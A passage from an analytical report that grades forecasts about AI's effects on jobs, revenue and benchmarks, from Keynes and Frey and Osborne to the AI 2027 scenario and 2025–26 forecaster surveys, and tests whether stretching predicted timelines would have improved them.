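- Private payrolls in the same release rose by 6,000, so it is a miss.
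- ADP, a company that processes payrolls, counted 76,000 new private jobs that month, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports. This is a clearer miss.
- The unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025, which is also a miss.
- Employers had 7.7 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). A grader would mark this as a miss too.

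The hit could easily become a miss. Payrolls had grown by 144,000 in October, and the margin of error for a monthly change is more than 100,000, so the first revision could turn the loss into a gain. The unemployment rate is also an imperfect measure to use instead. An economist at ING Bank told Xinhua that it fell more because people left the workforce than because employers created jobs.

The second judgement call is the meaning of "turmoil", which can also be disorder, with many people losing or changing jobs at once. Morningstar described the American job market as having "little hiring and little firing", which is closer to a freeze. If junior software engineers faced the same conditions, the claim is a strict miss under this reading and gets half a point for direction. The trend forecaster still gets a point, because hiring and firing were already low in April 2025.

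The next table combines the two calls. "Other series" means any of the four that show no job losses. For the jobs claim, the trend forecaster expects employers to keep adding jobs.

| "Turmoil" means | "Takes jobs" judged by | Scenario, strict | Scenario, directional | Trend, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Left out | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Total payrolls | 50% | 67% | 50% |
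| Fewer jobs for beginners | Other series | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Disorder | Left out | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Disorder | Total payrolls | 33% | 58% | 50% |
| Disorder | Other series | 17% | 42% | 67% |

The strict hit rate ranges from 17% to 50%, and the directional one from 42% to 67%, depending on two reasonable choices. Under strict grading, the scenario never beats the trend and ties with it once, because the country lost 6,000 jobs out of about 160 million.

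The choice of leading company matters about as much. If OpenAI replaces Anthropic and everything else stays as in the main score, revenue becomes a near miss. The valuation also loses its half point if OpenAI is worth roughly $1 trillion, which Sacra reports as OpenAI's minimum target for its listing. The scenario would then score 20% strictly and 40% with directional credit.

### Wording that would have made the other claims gradable

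"AI has started to take jobs" would be true if a single company had replaced one worker with AI, and some had probably done so before April 2025. Even large layoffs that companies link to AI don't establish that AI caused the cuts, because blaming new technology can sound better than admitting to weak sales. A more checkable prediction would have been that employers would name AI as the reason for at least 100,000 announced American job cuts in 2026, as counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. This would measure employers' stated reasons rather than AI's actual effect, but anyone could look it up.

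The claim that AI has created new jobs has the same problem. Together, the two claims are also compatible with employment rising, falling or staying the same. A forecast of the share of job advertisements on Indeed asking for AI skills would have been easy to check, though it would measure demand for those skills rather than job creation.

The creator of the Manifold market on the claim about computer science degrees required an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. This makes the question answerable but changes it. A new graduate's job includes much that no degree teaches, such as working with colleagues and finding out what a customer wants, so AI could know the whole curriculum and still be unable to replace a junior engineer. At one point, traders gave the redefined claim a 48% chance. A version closer to the original claim would have required one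 public AI system to pass the final exam of every required course at a named university, under the same rules as the students.

Scoring "making a killing" requires a specific level of pay and a defined group of workers. The prediction could have been that jobs supervising AI agents would advertise a median salary at least 50% above that of other software jobs. A scorer would still have had to decide which advertisements to count.

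A grader can score "turmoil" only after choosing a meaning for it. The scenario could have predicted that ADP's payroll records, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use, would show at least 10% fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 in December 2026 than in April 2025. Defining the leading company as "the American AI developer with the highest annualised revenue" would have been enough to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. A valuation claim should specify which shares to count.

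## Typical errors in past forecasts of technology and the economy

*AI 2027* predicted too large a rise in the stock market and too little revenue for the leading AI company. One scenario can't show which of these errors is typical, but larger sets of forecasts are available for comparison. Forecasters have mostly overestimated the effects of automation on jobs, while those predicting AI progress in 2024 and 2025 mostly underestimated it.

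### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's income prediction has already come true. Output per person is now four to five times its 1930 level in Britain, and roughly six to eight times in the United States, depending on the data series. The prediction required growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year for a century. Keynes thought it safe to say that technical efficiency in Europe was growing by more than 1% a year, but 1% growth would have raised living standards only 2.7-fold over that period. His prediction was therefore more accurate than a cautious extension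 of that trend, and he made it when many people expected decline.

The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. Employees of private American companies work about 34 hours a week on average. Working hours fell from roughly 60 a week in 1870 to a little under 50 by 1930, and the same pace would have brought them to just under 30 by 2030. Extending that trend would have given a much more accurate forecast than Keynes's. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says the decline ended in the 1980s and argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

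*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) treats Keynes's forecasts of productivity and working hours as two predictions, and a grader should score them separately. At today's productivity, an average American could earn the average income of 1930 in well under 15 hours a week. Keynes was right about how much people would be able to afford, but he wrongly expected them to use the gains to work much less.

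Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week has two possible defences. He wrote only that such a week "may put off the problem for a great while", which is closer to a proposal than a prediction. He also assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", but a major war followed and the world's population quadrupled. Metaculus annuls a question when its condition fails. But a grader who annuls the wrong forecast of hours because of the war should also annul the correct forecast of income, since Keynes reached both by the same reasoning.

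Keynes also got some of the timing wrong. He thought that within his own lifetime, people might be able to do all farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort. Rich countries did reach that level, but long after his death in 1946.

### The automation scare of 1964

In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, so jobs would stop being a reliable way to distribute income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income instead.

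"The Triple Revolution" (1964) gave no date for the disappearance of work, so nobody can say exactly when it was proved wrong. It did claim that the new era had already begun, but employment soon rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts that the fear of automation led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission, then faded when growth picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5%. A larger share of American adults have jobs today than in 1964.

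The memorandum looks less mistaken about American men aged 25 to 54. About 94% of them had jobs in the mid-1960s, compared with about 86% now. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline was caused by automation rather than by trade, disability benefits and other factors.

### The 47% estimate

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk from computers. They asked a group of machine learning experts whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to predict the answers from nine job characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted every job in an occupation with a probability of at least 70% as high risk.

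The headline figure depends heavily on that cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculate that a 50% cut-off would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, while a 90% cut-off would have put only 31% there.

Many readers took the 47% figure as a forecast. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a critique from a think tank that favours technology, pointed out that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. The original study rated insurance underwriters among the workers most at risk, but their number grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021. The number of recreational therapists, which it rated the safest, fell by 8.9%.

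Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They had indeed estimated which jobs machines could do, and had explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs machines would take or how soon. But they had also given readers reasons to expect a forecast. Coelli and Borland quote them as writing that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and that the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline. They had also mentioned "perhaps a decade or two".

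Coelli and Borland's test of Frey and Osborne's risk scores is fair under either reading, because it doesn't require any particular number of lost jobs. It checks only whether occupations with higher scores did worse than the others. From 2013 to 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, so the scores contained some information about direction. But economists already had a simpler predictor of which jobs would struggle, namely whether the work was routine. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for this baseline, the scores showed no additional skill that could be distinguished from chance.

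Osborne and Frey's own example of their model's success illustrates the gap between what a machine can do and what happens to jobs. The experts had thought that computers couldn't replace waiters, but the model predicted that they could. Osborne and Frey considered the model "proven right" when a restaurant chain without waiters, Eatsa, opened. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and the United States still has about two million waiters.

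### The official check of endangered occupations

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a review of 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as at risk. The review compared employment in 2008 and 2018, and separated the occupations that older computers had probably affected from those that only robots and AI were likely to affect.

| | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
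|---|---|---|
| Mainly exposed to robots and AI (such as truck drivers and translators) | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| Also exposed to older computers (such as cashiers and programmers) | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All endangered occupations | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| All jobs | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The occupations expected to show the new danger most clearly grew twice as fast as total employment. About 80 other occupations, including typists and telephone operators, each lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, but these losses amounted to only 3.8% of all jobs in 1999.

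The Bureau also looked at radiologists, whose work several AI researchers expected machines to take over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was pessimistic about radiology jobs over the next five to ten years. The number of American radiologists treating patients rose slightly until 2019, and the profession was still intact when the ten years ended.

The check stops in 2018, before AI could hold a conversation or write useful programs, so it provides little evidence about language models. The Bureau was also partly defending its own projections, which Frey and Osborne had criticised for lagging behind technology. Those projections were almost exactly right for the at-risk occupations as a group but often poor for individual ones. For example, the Bureau had expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3%, but it fell by 41%, which the Bureau attributes mostly to offshoring.

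Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends in 2033 at the latest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will grow from 170.0 million to 175.2 million by 2034, while office and administrative jobs will shrink by 3.9%, or about 762,000. These projections assume that technology advances at its past pace, so they can't rule out a larger change. In a later, more cautious reappraisal, Frey and Osborne expected that firms would mostly keep people involved because AI makes mistakes, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*.

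### Two forecasts for 2025

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. 48% said yes and 52% said no, though this was an open canvass rather than a representative sample. The United States added about 20 million jobs by 2025, and unemployment fell. This seems to support the optimists but doesn't quite settle the question, because no statistical agency counts the jobs that AI and robots displace or create, and employment would have grown with the population in any case.

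The split is hard to score. If a grader treats it as a 48% probability of net job losses and accepts that no net losses occurred, the squared error is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

The World Economic Forum surveyed large employers in 2020 and reported that by 2025, a new division of labour between people and machines may displace 85 million jobs in 26 economies and create 97 million. These totals have the same problem as Pew's question and are also hedged with "may". The Forum's next two reports each reversed the direction of the net change. In 2023 it expected a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, and in 2025 a net gain of 78 million by 2030. The reports covered different numbers of workers and different causes, so the reversals don't reflect inconsistency alone, but they suggest that the totals weren't very reliable.

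Another forecast in the 2020 report is easier to check. Employers said that machines performed 33% of work tasks and expected the share to reach 47% by 2025. Three years later, employers put it at 34%, while steady progress would have brought it to about 41%. These figures are employers' impressions rather than measurements, but the same kind of respondent supplied both the forecast and the outcome.

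### The survey of AI forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter history, because until recently hardly anyone attached numbers and dates to them. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most respondents had worked on AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI.

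| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
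| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high for one of the five benchmarks, too low for two and nearly exact for the other two. The largest errors were for revenue, which was almost twice the forecast, and public concern, which was less than a third of the forecast.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. In proportional terms, the outdated starting value explains slightly less than half of the miss, and the respondents' underestimate of growth explains the rest. A grader who doesn't check starting values may attribute errors in the survey's data to the forecasters.

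### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in that survey. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue, predicting $17 billion. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. She scored them early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

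| Task | Her probability | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple story game as good as the worst ones on sale | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | On track |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
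| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Ambiguous |
| Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not done |
| Make an outstanding text game | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not done |

Cotra calls a prediction "falsified" once AI has done the task. This label can confuse readers because she had expected AI to manage the first five tasks. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

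The table doesn't clearly support that. If AI was equally likely to complete each task in any month of the year, her probabilities imply that it should have completed about 3.7 of the ten by mid-August. It had completed three, counting the story game, or four with the mathematics paper. The assumption is a little too generous to her forecasts, because AI improves during the year and should complete more tasks towards the end. But on these ten tasks alone, she could have been well calibrated.

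Her evidence is stronger for particular subjects. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in videos and party planning. She gave the mathematics paper credit "in spirit" because AI had found the proofs, although several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to publish. Two AI models helped her with the grading, and their grades for the birthday party differed. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she notes tend to be easier for AI. Jobs usually include a lot of work that is hard to specify, so her results may be of little use in predicting how soon AI could do them.

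### Benjamin Todd's review

Todd (2026) makes the broadest claim that forecasters have been too cautious, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by himself and others, many of them from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

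Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

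Forecasts of use and revenue were also mostly too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies looks too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined total of about $130 billion by late autumn. Cotra's median of $110 billion was closer, though still too low.

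Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic overall. According to Todd, what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The review's title is about underestimation, but the economy was the one subject in it where cautious forecasters did well.

Todd describes two mistakes that other forecasters could learn from. When he wrote his first forecasts, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI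 Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

### Which errors recur

Keynes got the direction right and the timing wrong, as forecasters are often said to do. The recent surveys did too, but getting the direction right meant little because nobody expected benchmark scores or AI revenue to fall. Employment is a better test because it can plausibly rise or fall, and "The Triple Revolution" (1964) and nearly half of Pew's experts probably got its direction wrong.

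Forecasters are commonly thought to understand what a technology can do but to expect people to adopt it sooner than they do. The older record supports this view, as do the scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who all predicted technology better than its effects. More recently, use and spending have both grown faster than forecast, which contradicts the view if adoption is measured that way. The view fits much better if adoption means replacing workers. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate the optimists predict but more useful at the rate the sceptics predict, though it thinks revenue may be an exception. That would make sense if companies can spend heavily on a tool long before it changes how many people they employ.

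The pattern with the most support in both records is that forecasters overestimate the social changes they associate with a new technology. Working hours, mass unemployment and public alarm about AI all changed less than predicted. This does not show that society changes slowly, because these are only the changes forecasters had in mind. Keynes did not mention that most married women would take paid jobs, which changed working life in rich countries as much as a shorter week would have. Audits of his predictions will not count that change, because he made no prediction about it.

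The idea that forecasters extend steady trends too far does badly. Keynes erred by expecting hours to fall faster than the trend, and Todd by expecting AI to improve more slowly than the latest one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures give a mixed answer. Five of its endangered occupations had shrunk by more than 15% from 1999 to 2009, and for four of them, assuming the same decline again would have beaten the official projection for 2008–18. In contrast, the very fast growth in jobs for translators and financial advisers slowed sharply. (The two periods come from slightly different data.)

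Past forecasts are not consistently optimistic or gloomy either. Keynes was cheerful and the 1964 group was alarmed, though both expected machines to do most of the work. The contrast between old and recent forecasts is also smaller when they are compared on the same quantity. Forecasters who expected little change in total employment were right in the 1960s, in the 2010s and over the past 18 months. The underestimates concern AI's abilities and revenue, for which the older forecasts contain few comparable figures.

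### Famous forecasts and quiet ones

The record of older forecasts probably exaggerates how wrong forecasters were, because alarming forecasts become famous. Frey and Osborne's study had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019. Researchers at the University of Mannheim used a similar approach and estimated that 9% of jobs were at risk, but few people outside the field remember their figure.

Some less dramatic forecasts were very good. Osborne and Frey recall that in 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted a decline in routine jobs, since computers are best at work that follows clear rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar conclusion that year from case studies of offices. Later research confirmed that such jobs had declined since 1980. Neither forecast gave a date, which makes them hard to score strictly, but a reader in 1960 would have learned more from them than from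 a prediction of mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey chose these examples to defend their own method, so the examples aren't a representative sample.

Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether forecasters should correct for a history of exaggerated hopes for AI. The answer depends on which past forecasts one examines. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right".

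The recent record has its own selection problem. Todd and Cotra published their reviews in a year of exceptionally fast progress, and people who follow AI closely are more likely to score past forecasts. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, since one better model can improve all of them. Eighteen months of underestimates on many benchmarks may therefore reflect little more than one large, repeated mistake.

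Grading choices can also produce a bias. Frey and Osborne's forecast looks extremely pessimistic if the grader reads "at risk" as "will disappear", but much less so if the grader only compares occupations with one another. Cotra's forecasts look too slow mainly if the grader credits AI with the mathematics paper.

### Whether stretching the dates would have helped

A popular correction for hype is to assume that everything will take twice as long. The table applies this correction to eight of the forecasts above by halving the predicted growth rate for living standards, jobs and revenue, and halving the predicted change for the rest. The row for Frey and Osborne uses their critics' interpretation of the study, as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear over 20 years.

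| Forecast | As made | At half the pace | Outcome | Did halving help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards by 2030, compared with 1930 | 4–8 times | 2–2.8 times | 4–8 times (so far) | No |
| Weekly working hours by 2030 | 15 | about 32 | about 34 (so far) | Yes |
| American jobs, 2013–18 | −15% | −8% | about +9% | Slightly |
| Tasks done by machines, 2023 | 41% | 37% | 34% | Yes |
| AI revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $9 billion | $30.4 billion | No |
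| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 21% | 40.7% | No |
| SWE-bench, end of 2025 | 88% | 72% | 80.9% | No |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.625% | Yes |

Halving the predicted pace of change improves half of the forecasts, those about work and public opinion, but makes the ones about income, revenue and what AI can do less accurate. Even an improved forecast can misdescribe what happened. Working hours fell for about fifty years and then stopped falling, rather than falling at half the pace Keynes predicted. Slowing the pace also can't correct a forecast that gets the direction wrong, such as one that employment will fall when it is rising.

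Allowing up to three times as long as predicted would have been about right for the promises of AI company leaders. Events in *AI 2027* have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, so allowing slightly more time would have improved most of its dates but made its revenue forecast worse. The scenario put its leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was already around $65 billion.

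It would be safer to correct each kind of claim using past forecast errors for the same quantity. Claims about total employment would start from little change, and claims about AI revenue and benchmarks would start from the latest measured growth rate. Even this can fail when the pace changes. Cotra was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025. For 2026 she predicted that AI could complete programming tasks that take a person 24 hours, but by early March she already considered that too conservative.
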